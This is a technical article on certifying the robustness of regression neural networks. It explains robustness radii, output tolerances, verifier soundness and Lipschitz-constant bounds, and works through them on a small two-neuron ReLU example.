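# Robustness radius and Lipschitz constants in the certification of neural networks for regression

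## Regression networks, input perturbations and proofs of robustness

A regression network is a neural network whose output is a number on a continuous scale, such as the stress in an aircraft part or the voltage at one point of a power grid. Its inputs are usually measurements, which contain errors. Robustness certification means trying to prove that errors up to a certain size cannot change the output by more than the application can accept. The robustness radius at a given input is the largest error size for which this is true. One way to prove a lower bound on the radius is to use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply a function can rise or fall. Researchers developed much of the theory for classifiers, which are networks that assign an input to a category, and parts of it need to be restated for regression.

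### How a ReLU network computes its output

Most of this work concerns feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t). It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The network takes a vector of inputs x and processes it layer by layer. Each hidden layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases) and applies ReLU to every entry. With m hidden layers:

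z₀ = x  
zₖ = ReLU(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, m  
f(x) = w·zₘ + c

The last step is a weighted sum with no ReLU, so the output can be negative. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. A neuron is active at an input if the number entering its ReLU is positive, and inactive otherwise.

If we know which neurons are active, every ReLU either leaves its input unchanged or outputs zero, so the network reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, call the list of active and inactive neurons an activation pattern, and the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. The graph of the network therefore consists of flat facets that meet at creases. Within one region the gradient, the vector of the output's rates of change with respect to each input,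 is constant. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of the related term "linear region" in use, so counts from different papers may not match. A layer of d neurons allows up to 2ᵈ patterns, which is why exact reasoning about large networks requires so much computation.

### Regression needs a stated tolerance

A classifier computes one score per category and picks the category with the highest score. This gives a ready-made definition of robustness, namely that the chosen category stays the same when the input is perturbed. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) write this as an inequality in which the chosen category's score minus any other score must stay above zero for every perturbed input. The decision boundary is where this difference reaches zero, and the network itself determines its location.

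A regression network has no such boundary. Almost any change in the input moves the output a little, so a demand for an unchanged output would fail nearly everywhere. Somebody who knows the application has to state how much movement is acceptable. One extra unit of predicted stress may be trivial for a part with a wide safety margin and serious for a part near its limit. This number is the output tolerance, δ. Writing x₀ for the reference input and ε for the perturbation size, the largest allowed change to the input, the requirement is

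|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ for every x within distance ε of x₀.

Zhang and Frank (2026) set the same goal in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* but swap the letters, using ε for the tolerance and δ for the perturbation. They measure the change from the model's own output at the reference input because that output is available in operation, whereas the true value may be unknown. The drawback is that a network can pass even if it steadily predicts half the true stress. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not whether it is correct.

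### Norms and the ball of perturbed inputs

"Within distance ε" needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a vector of errors v = (v₁, …, vₙ). Two norms matter most here:

- The ℓ2 norm, ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²), is ordinary straight-line length.
- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|, is the largest single error.

The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within ε of x₀. With two inputs, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε. The square, or box in higher dimensions, suits sensors that may each be off by up to ε in either direction, regardless of the other sensors' errors. The ℓ2 ball limits the combined error, so if one sensor is off by the full ε, the rest must be exact.

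The gap between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms widens quickly as inputs are added. With 100 inputs, a corner of the ℓ∞ box lies at an ℓ2 distance of 10ε from the centre. A guarantee for ε = 0.1 is therefore much stronger in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm, and a value of ε means little without its norm. Using a single ε for all inputs also assumes that they have comparable scales, because an error of 0.1 volts can't be compared with an error of 0.1 degrees until the inputs are normalised.

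### Why sampling proves nothing about the rest of the ball

The requirement can be tested by running the network on perturbed inputs sampled from the ball and checking whether each output stays within the tolerance. A single output outside the tolerance shows that the network violates the requirement, but no number of passing samples can prove that it meets the requirement, because the ball contains infinitely many other inputs.

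Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) turn this into a short proof in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*. If the bad inputs fill a fraction p of the ball, then N independent, uniform samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For any fixed N, this probability approaches 1 as p approaches 0. The function in their proof jumps from 0 to 1 on the bad set. A ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump, but three ReLU neurons can form a triangular spike of any width, and the argument also works with a spike.

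Random testing can miss violations even when the network's output has no contrived spike. Suppose a network has 20 sensor inputs and its output leaves the tolerance only if all 20 errors push it upwards. Such inputs fill at most 1/2²⁰ of the box, about a millionth. A test with 100,000 random samples would miss all of them about 91% of the time.

Adversarial attacks follow the gradient towards counterexamples, which are inputs that break the stated property, and they find many that random sampling misses. But a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none. *SoundnessBench* (2024) illustrates this with 26 networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples. The training procedure made the networks satisfy the property at most other inputs, so that attacks would have trouble finding the planted ones.

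### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a set at once. Many verifiers do this by looking for a violation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a set of inputs and a set of undesired outputs, and the verifier must determine whether any of those inputs leads to any of those outputs. For a regression network, the undesired outputs lie above f(x₀) + δ or below f(x₀) − δ. The verifier can check each side with a separate query. If it determines that no such input exists on either side, this proves the requirement.

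A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A sound verifier can compute an upper bound on the largest change in the output instead of the exact value. If the bound is within the tolerance, the property holds. Suppose the output can change by at most 0.15 and the tolerance is 0.2. A sound verifier that derives an upper bound of 0.18 proves the property. One that derives 0.25 is also sound, but it has to answer "unknown" even though the property is true.

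A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. A complete verifier with a one-hour limit will therefore also return "unknown" on some problems.

The field treats unsoundness as far worse than an inconclusive result. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the offending input, because the organisers can check it by running the network. They have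 no equally quick way to check a claimed proof.

An implementation of a sound method can still be unsound. *SoundnessBench* exposed bugs in three established verifiers, among them α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small margin. As Ladner and colleagues point out, one tool could then prove a property, another could refute it, and the rules could count both as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output meets the conditions for a violation only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the example no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof.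 Verdicts in cases extremely close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the arithmetic, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the last decimals of a certified value.

### The Lipschitz constant

Gokavarapu and colleagues also point out that a sampling argument lacks assurance that the tested points cover the ball. A limit on the function's steepness provides that assurance. If the output can never change by more than L times the change in the input, and every point of the ball lies within h of a tested point, then every untested output is within L·h of a tested one. A grid of tests is rarely practical, since ten values for each of 20 inputs already makes 10²⁰ tests, but a limit on steepness is useful even without one.

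The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest such limit, that is, the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y in the domain.

The global Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y in the domain. The local Lipschitz constant L(R) is defined the same way, but only for x and y within R of the reference input. Both constants depend on the norm. The definition applies directly to the output of a ReLU regression network because that output is continuous. A classifier's final answer jumps from one category to another, so it has no Lipschitz constant in this sense, and the theory has to be applied to the classifier's scores instead.

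We can find the Lipschitz constant from the gradient instead of checking every pair of inputs, which is impossible. Consider a linear function f(x) = c·x + b, whose gradient is c everywhere. A step v changes the output by c·v = c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ. If ‖v‖∞ ≤ 1, each vᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so the change is largest when vᵢ is 1 where cᵢ is positive and −1 where cᵢ is negative. The change is then |c₁| + … + |cₙ|, the ℓ1 norm of c. If instead ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1, the largest change is ‖c‖₂, which comes from a step of length 1 in the direction of c. This largest change is called the dual norm of c. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function is therefore the dual norm of its gradient.

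The result carries over to a piecewise linear function, with the largest gradient in place of the only one:

1. Draw the straight segment from x to y and cut it wherever it crosses a crease. On each piece the function is linear.
2. The output changes along a piece by at most the length of the piece times the dual norm of the gradient there, and so by at most the length times the largest dual norm of any region.
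3. The pieces lie on one line, so their lengths add up to ‖x − y‖. The total change is at most the largest dual norm times ‖x − y‖, and the Lipschitz constant cannot exceed that norm.
4. It cannot be smaller either. Two points inside the steepest region, placed along its worst direction, reach the ratio exactly.

For a smooth function, the mean value theorem replaces steps 1 to 3. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove a general version for any pair of norms and for functions with several outputs. They state it for any open set of inputs, but the argument works only if the segment between x and y stays inside the set. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, assume convexity, which guarantees this, for the equality in their ℓ2 version. Perturbation balls are convex, so they meet this condition.

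The creases, where no gradient exists, can be ignored because the largest value already occurs inside a region. Software can still compute the wrong slope at a crease. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be zero, and therefore returns a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0.

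### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to show all of this at work, and most later calculations can use it too:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂)

The network g has one hidden layer with two neurons, P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and Q = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂). At the reference input (1, 0), both neurons output 1 and g(1, 0) = 0. Perturbations are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and the tolerance is δ = 0.2, so the acceptable outputs run from −0.2 to 0.2.

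The creases are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 0. They cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges, one for each activation pattern.

| Active neurons | Where | Output g | Gradient | ℓ1 norm of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0 | 0.5x₂ | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| P only | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Q only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0 | −x₁ − 0.5x₂ | (−1, −0.5) | 1.5 |
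| Neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The reference input lies in the wedge where both neurons are active. The two x₁ terms cancel there, so only x₂ affects the output. g is steepest in the wedge where only P is active, which is across the x₂ axis from the reference input. Moving from (−1.1, 1.4) to (−1, 1.5) stays inside that wedge, changes each input by 0.1 and raises the output from 0.3 to 0.5. The ratio is 2, the largest value in the last column, so the global Lipschitz constant of g in the ℓ∞ norm is 2. The gradient at the reference input is a quarter of that size.

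## Output deviation and robustness radius: two ways to state the requirement

The requirement that |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ for every x within ε of x₀ contains two numbers, and an engineer can fix one and solve for the other. Fixing the perturbation size ε leads to the worst-case output deviation, the largest change in the output anywhere in the ball:

D(ε) = max |f(x) − f(x₀)| over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

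Fixing the output tolerance δ leads to the robustness radius:

r = the largest ε for which D(ε) ≤ δ.

Since D(0) = 0, the radius is never negative. If the output stays within the tolerance however far the input moves, the radius is infinite.

### The radius as the inverse of the deviation

D never decreases as ε grows. A larger ball contains every smaller ball around the same input, so enlarging it can only add candidates for the maximum. This makes two statements equivalent:

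r ≥ ε if and only if D(ε) ≤ δ.

1. Suppose D(ε) ≤ δ. Then ε is one of the values that satisfy the condition, and r, the largest of them, is at least ε.
2. Suppose r ≥ ε. Then D(ε) ≤ D(r) because D never decreases, and D(r) ≤ δ by the definition of r.

Step 2 assumes that a largest ε exists. This is true for a ReLU network with a finite radius because the output is continuous. An input at distance exactly r is the limit of inputs slightly closer to x₀, and if the output stays within the tolerance for all of those, it does so at the limit too. The output of a model built from decision trees can jump at such a point. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019), which covers such models, applies the requirement only at distances strictly below ε. The equivalence then holds for them too.

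The robustness radius can be very sensitive to the tolerance δ where the output deviation D is flat. Suppose the output rises steadily by 0.2 within a distance of 0.1 and then stays constant until the distance reaches 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.2 the radius is 0.5, but with a tolerance of 0.19 it is just under 0.1.

In the example network g, the numbers entering neurons P and Q differ by 0.5x₂. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so |g(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 0.5|x₂|, which is at most 0.5ε within ε of the reference input (1, 0). The input (1 + ε, ε) reaches this limit because both neurons are active there, so D(ε) = 0.5ε. This equals the tolerance of 0.2 at ε = 0.4, so the robustness radius of g at (1, 0) is 0.4.

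### Several outputs and other kinds of tolerance

A network that estimates the voltage at every point of a power grid has many outputs. *Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance for Time-Synchronized Distribution System* (Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues, 2023) measures the change in the outputs of such a network with the ℓ∞ norm, so D(ε) is the largest change in any single output. One tolerance for all outputs makes sense only if they share a unit and matter equally. Otherwise each output j needs its own tolerance δⱼ and has its own radius rⱼ. The radius of the whole network is then the smallest rⱼ, because the requirement fails as soon as one output leaves its tolerance.

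A relative tolerance is a percentage of the prediction's magnitude, for example δ = 0.05·|f(x₀)|. It is a fixed number at any given reference input, so the definitions stay the same, but it varies from input to input. When the prediction is close to zero, the tolerance becomes too small to be useful. In the example, g(1, 0) = 0, so the tolerance is zero and so is the radius. Taking the larger of an absolute and a relative tolerance avoids this problem.

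Errors in one direction may also matter more than errors in the other. Predicting too little stress in an aircraft part is dangerous, while predicting too much may only cause an unnecessary inspection. An engineer can set separate tolerances for upward and downward changes. Each tolerance gives a radius, and the smaller of the two is the robustness radius.

### What each number tells an engineer

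To use D(ε), an engineer first chooses a perturbation size and then gets a change in the units of the output. This suits someone who knows the sensors and wants to know how much error to expect in the prediction. To use the radius, the engineer first chooses a tolerance and then gets a margin in the units of the input, which can be compared with the sensor noise.

In the example, sensors with errors of up to 0.1 can move the output by at most D(0.1) = 0.05, a quarter of the tolerance. The radius is 0.4, so the errors could be four times as large without breaking the requirement. The two margins agree because D grows in proportion to ε. Another network might also have D(0.1) = 0.05 but change its output by 5 at a distance of 0.11. A slightly worse sensor would then break the requirement, which the radius would reveal but D(0.1) would not. To find out how far the output can exceed the tolerance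 beyond the radius, the engineer needs D at larger perturbation sizes, because the radius alone does not show this.

D(ε) also stays valid if a customer tightens the tolerance δ, while r stays valid if somebody replaces the sensors. Only the comparison with δ, or with the sensor noise, changes. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) gives this as a practical reason to compute the largest tolerable perturbation, which can serve as a formal interface between the sensors and the network so that engineers can design the two separately. The paper's networks are classifiers, but the argument does not depend on that.

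### From decision boundaries to tolerances

The radius comes from work on classifiers, where it is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues defined the pointwise robustness of a classifier as the smallest ε at which its label can change. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) calls the same quantity the robustness radius and credits the definition to a 2017 paper by Wang and colleagues. In *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025), Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues describe how the two main kinds of method bound the radius, with a successful attack giving an upper bound and a certificate giving a lower bound.

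In regression, the set where f(x) = f(x₀) + δ or f(x) = f(x₀) − δ takes the place of the decision boundary. For g, this set consists of the lines x₂ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.4 near the reference input, both at a distance of 0.4. A classifier has one boundary for all inputs, but in regression the boundary depends on the reference input, which never lies on it. A continuous regression network therefore has a positive radius at every input for any positive tolerance, whereas a classifier's radius shrinks to zero as the input approaches the decision boundary.

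This difference matters when someone wants one radius for a whole network. Cheng and colleagues define maximum resilience for each class over all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability at least α times that of any other class. The bound is the largest total perturbation (the sum of the absolute changes) below which the class stays among the k most probable. If α were 1, inputs with tied probabilities could make the bound zero. A regression network on a closed and bounded domain needs no such confidence threshold, because the smallest radius over the whole domain is positive.

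Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten leaves its decisions and radii unchanged. Converting a regression network's output from centimetres to millimetres also multiplies it by ten, but the radius shrinks unless the tolerance δ is converted too. A regression radius therefore means little unless the author states δ.

### The radius in work on regression

Much of the work on regression fixes the perturbation size. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) looks for the largest deviation within a fixed ε, on the grounds that regression has no natural margins. It uses gradient attacks, which can only give lower bounds on D(ε). The verification competition VNN-COMP also uses queries with fixed input sets. According to Ladner and colleagues, its 2026 edition includes three convolutional regression networks for aircraft maintenance that predict how much longer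 a component will last.

Elements of the radius appeared earlier in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which considered the requirement that outputs differ by no more than a tolerance for every pair of nearby inputs, not just around one reference input. Katz and colleagues encoded this requirement with two copies of the network, which doubled the number of ReLU neurons, and could prove it only for small networks. In 2023, Azimian and colleagues posed the radius question directly for a regression network, under the name "trustworthiness". They looked for the smallest change in the measurements that causes a given error in the estimated voltages, and compared it with the permitted measurement error.

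Another approach builds on randomised smoothing, which replaces a model's output with the average of its outputs on many noisy copies of the input. *RS-Reg* (2024) extended it to regression with a probabilistic definition of robustness. Zhang and Frank certify a radius for the smoothed model and argue that limits on how far a continuous prediction can move are a basic safety need in fields such as autonomous navigation. They object that earlier smoothing methods, including *RS-Reg*, guarantee closeness to the original model's output, although people actually use the smoothed model.

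Zhang and Frank obtain the radius by inverting an upper bound on the deviation. This works for any upper bound U(ε) ≥ D(ε), because U(ε) ≤ δ implies D(ε) ≤ δ and therefore r ≥ ε. For g, the loose bound U(ε) = 0.8ε reaches the tolerance at ε = 0.25, so it certifies that radius instead of the true 0.4. A Lipschitz constant gives the simplest such bound.

Tool support for regression is still uneven. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues found in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) that some training and verification methods handle only classification. Their task also had no predefined safe region, so they defined safety as staying close to a target path. Elsaleh and colleagues define the robustness radius broadly enough to include a bounded change in the output, but they tested their method for computing it on a classifier.

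### Is the radius easier to compute?

The exact radius is no easier to compute than the deviation. Deciding whether r ≥ ε is the same as deciding whether D(ε) ≤ δ, which is an ordinary verification problem. Katz and colleagues showed that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No method can therefore solve it in polynomial time for all networks unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that this is true.

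Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the proof. The original argument used a violating input as the solution to check, without showing that the input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. They used the activation pattern instead, because a linear program can find a suitable input for a fixed pattern in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one layer and one output.

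One of their techniques gives a short proof for the radius itself. The proof starts with a logical formula that has n ≥ 4 true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause lists three different variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is the NP-complete problem 3SAT. The network has one input xᵢ per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and every entry of the reference input is ½.

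1. For each variable, add |xᵢ − ½|, which two ReLU neurons can compute. Within ½ of the reference input, this term is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1.
2. For each clause, let s be the sum of its three entries, counting xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. Subtract ReLU(1 − s)/m. This penalty is zero if an assignment of zeros and ones satisfies the clause and 1/m if it does not.
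3. At the reference input the output is 0. A satisfying assignment raises it to n/2. If none exists, every assignment incurs a penalty of at least 1/m. Moving the inputs off 0 and 1 by a total of t loses t from step 1 and recovers at most t/m of a clause's penalty, so the output never exceeds n/2 − 1/m. It also never falls below −1.

With δ = n/2 − 1/m, the radius is at least ½ exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, so a fast method for computing radii would also solve 3SAT quickly.

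Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that the robustness radius is hard even to approximate when changes to the input are measured in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up their absolute values. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons.

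Such results concern the worst case, and a lower bound can still be good enough for a particular network. On small classifiers, Weng and colleagues obtained certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values, more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver. If the true radius is ten times what the application needs, a bound three times too small is still sufficient. The gap can be larger, however. *LEVIS* (2024) compares an exact method with a simple Lipschitz bound on networks that predict how to run a power grid at the lowest cost. The exact radii were about 2 to 10 times as large as those from the Lipschitz bound, depending on the norm.

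An application that needs a radius of η can also save computation by checking the requirement once, at ε = η, instead of finding the exact radius. Finding the exact radius takes a series of such checks, usually by repeatedly halving an interval. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to locate the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The solver finished only 185 of them before the time limit, even when it reused information from earlier checks.

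Smaller balls are usually easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested one network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, with 5 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, to see whether its advice could change under perturbations of different sizes. Their results for three of the five inputs were:

| Perturbation size (ℓ∞) | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | violation, 135 s | proof, 863 s | proof, 14,560 s |
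| 0.075 | violation, 239 s | proof, 436 s | proof, 4,344 s |
| 0.05 | violation, 24 s | proof, 99 s | proof, 1,331 s |
| 0.025 | proof, 609 s | proof, 53 s | proof, 221 s |
| 0.01 | proof, 57 s | proof, 1 s | proof, 6 s |

For input 5, reducing the ball to one tenth the size cut the time to about 1/2,400. For input 1, the slowest run was the proof at 0.025, the largest size for which the property held. Finding violations at larger sizes took less time because the search stops at the first one.

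The main reason is that a small ball crosses few creases. A neuron that stays active, or stays inactive, throughout the ball is called stable, and a verifier can treat it as linear. Only unstable neurons add to the number of activation patterns, each of which needs its own linear program. Ten unstable neurons require at most 1,024 programs, but 50 could require about 10¹⁵. Sälzer and Lange prove the corresponding general result, that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. In the example, both neurons of g are stable up to ε = 0.5, so a verifier could find the radius of 0.4 by considering only one pattern.

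The radius has no advantage when ε is the same, because computing D(ε) in a small ball is just as easy. The practical difference is that if a proof at ε = 0.1 runs out of time, a successful proof at 0.05 still gives a certified radius of 0.05, and the engineer can ask whether better sensors would bring the noise below it.

### When a large radius means little

A network that outputs the same number for every input is useless, yet its radius is infinite at every tolerance. Less obviously, halving every output of g doubles its radius to 0.8 without making any prediction more informative. A radius should therefore be reported with a measure of accuracy. For classifiers, Brau and colleagues use robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model is both correct and robust at a given ε. A regression version could count the inputs whose error is acceptable and whose radius is at least η.

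Stability and correctness are separate contributions to the total error. If y is the true value at the reference input, then

|f(x) − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − y|.

A certificate limits the first term on the right to δ but does not limit the second. If the application can accept a total error of 0.5 and the prediction at the reference input is wrong by 0.3, the tolerance should be at most 0.2. Azimian and colleagues allow the deviation to be measured from the true value instead, which can come from a simulation. A prediction that is wrong by more than the tolerance then fails even when the input is not perturbed.

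A network can also be too stable. Suppose the true stress changes by 1 between two inputs, but the network's prediction changes by at most 0.2. The errors at the two inputs must add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Ignoring a change in the input is helpful if the change comes from sensor noise and harmful if the load on the part has really changed, but the network receives the same numbers in both cases.

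The radius of a network with many outputs is the smallest of the outputs' radii. If 99 outputs have a radius of 0.4 and one has a radius of 0.02, the network's radius is 0.02. This is correct if every output must stay within its tolerance. But if the sensitive output matters little, its tolerance may be too strict, and listing the radii separately makes that easier to see.

Averages over inputs have the opposite problem. Suppose 99 test inputs have a radius of 0.5, one has a radius of 0.01, and the application needs 0.05. The average is about 0.495, almost ten times the requirement, although one input fails it. Two statistics that Bastani and colleagues use for classifiers would also work for regression. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with a radius at or below a threshold. Adversarial severity is the average radius among only those inputs, so smaller values are worse. At a threshold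 of 0.05, the frequency is 1% and the severity is 0.01, and neither would change if the other 99 radii doubled.

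## How a Lipschitz constant guarantees a radius

If a network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, then moving the output by δ takes an input change of at least δ/L. This gives a lower bound on the robustness radius:

r ≥ δ/L.

The proof has two steps:

1. Take any input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ/L. By the definition of L, |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ L·‖x − x₀‖ ≤ L·(δ/L) = δ.
2. This is true of every such x, so D(δ/L) ≤ δ, which is equivalent to r ≥ δ/L.

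*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the argument with a double cone. Two lines with slopes L and −L pass through the reference point, and the function's graph must stay between them. The certified radius is the distance from the reference point at which the lines reach the limit of the tolerance.

The proof also works with any number larger than L, which only makes the certified radius smaller. It fails with a number smaller than L. Weng and colleagues estimate L from sampled gradients, which can miss the largest one, so their robustness score is an estimate and does not certify a radius.

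For a linear function, the bound δ/L equals the true radius, because a step in the worst direction changes the output by exactly L times the step's length. Any gap between the two therefore comes from an overestimate of L or from the network's nonlinearity.

### Why classifiers need an extra factor

In a classifier, the margin takes the place of the tolerance. The margin M is the difference between the highest score and the runner-up, and the decision can change only when it reaches zero. If the vector of scores changes by an ℓ2 length of s, the highest score can fall by s/√2 while the runner-up rises by s/√2, which reduces the margin by √2·s. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector, the certified radius is therefore M/(√2·L). *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) builds this condition into classifier training. In the general formula of Brau and colleagues, which uses the same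 norm for inputs and scores, L is multiplied by 2 for ℓ∞, √2 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1.

A regression network with one output doesn't need the factor of √2 because the limits f(x₀) + δ and f(x₀) − δ are fixed. With L = 2 in the ℓ2 norm, a classifier with a margin of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.35, while a regression network with a tolerance of 1 has a certified radius of 0.5.

The factor is also unnecessary in classification if L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores, since that difference is a single number. The factor can be needed in regression if the requirement concerns the difference between two outputs, such as the voltage drop between two points of a grid, unless L is computed for the drop itself.

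If each output j has its own tolerance δⱼ and Lipschitz constant Lⱼ, the certified radius of the network is the smallest δⱼ/Lⱼ. A single constant that bounds the combined change in all outputs can also certify a radius, but one steep output makes that constant large for every output. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute constants for chosen inputs and outputs, and recommend this when the outputs are distinct physical quantities.

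### A local constant holds only inside its ball

The global constant L depends on the steepest part of the network, which may be far from the reference input. The local constant L(R) covers only inputs within R of it and is often much smaller. But it would be a mistake to replace L with L(R) in the formula and stop there. The inequality behind L(R) applies only if x is inside the ball, so the certified radius is

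min{R, δ/L(R)}.

A network with one input and one neuron shows why the certified radius must be limited to R. Let h(t) = 10·ReLU(t − 1), with reference input 0 and tolerance δ = 0.2. The output is constant up to t = 1, so L(0.5) = 0 and δ/L(0.5) is infinite, but the output exceeds the tolerance for every t above 1.02. With the limit, the certified radius is 0.5 for R = 0.5 and 1 for R = 1. For any R above 1, the ball includes the steep part, so L(R) = 10 and the certified radius falls to 0.02.

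The choice of R therefore matters, because a small ball limits the certified radius directly, while a large one may include steep regions, which raise L(R). Xu and Sivaranjani found that their local bounds approach the size of the gradient at the centre as the ball shrinks. This brings δ/L(R) to its maximum, but R is then too small for this to help. The best choice is the largest R for which R·L(R) ≤ δ, and bisection finds it because R·L(R) never decreases as R grows. Software usually computes an upper bound on L(R), which may sometimes fall as R grows, but the certified radius is valid for each R tried, so an engineer can keep the largest radius found.

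This local guarantee comes from Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Their theorem for classifiers replaces δ with the margin between two classes, and L(R) with the largest gradient of the score difference within the ball. It takes the smallest result over all rival classes, then chooses the R that makes this result largest. They prove it by integrating the gradient along the segment from x₀ to x, which requires a differentiable network. Weng and colleagues extended the theorem to ReLU networks by using directional derivatives, which exist even where the network isn't differentiable.

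In networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko's local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They explain that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep only at the transitions, so a global constant mostly measures the steepness of the transitions. A regression network need not be flat over large regions, so a local constant helps only where the network is less steep near the reference input than elsewhere.

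### Certified radii for the example network

The example network is g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), with reference input (1, 0), tolerance 0.2 and the ℓ∞ norm. Its true radius is 0.4. The quickest way to bound L is to multiply the norms of the layers. In the ℓ∞ norm, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The rows of the first layer are (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), so its norm is 2. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so it contributes a factor of 1. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the last layer also has norm 2, and the product is 4.

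| Lipschitz constant used | Value | Certified radius | Share of the true radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4 | 0.05 | 1/8 |
| Exact global constant | 2 | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| Exact local constant, R between 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | all of it |

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives two reasons why a Lipschitz certificate can be loose, and both appear in the table. One is that the bound on L is too large. The bound of 4, the product of the layers' norms, combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The first layer reaches its norm when both inputs rise, which raises both neurons, but the last layer reaches its norm only when one neuron rises and the other falls by the same amount.

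The other reason is that even the exact constant is the steepest slope anywhere, which can be steeper than the slope near x₀. The slope of 2 occurs only in the wedge where P is active and Q is not, and no input within 1 of x₀ is inside that wedge. Up to R = 0.5, the ball stays in a wedge where the network is linear, with g = 0.5x₂, so the certificate is exact.

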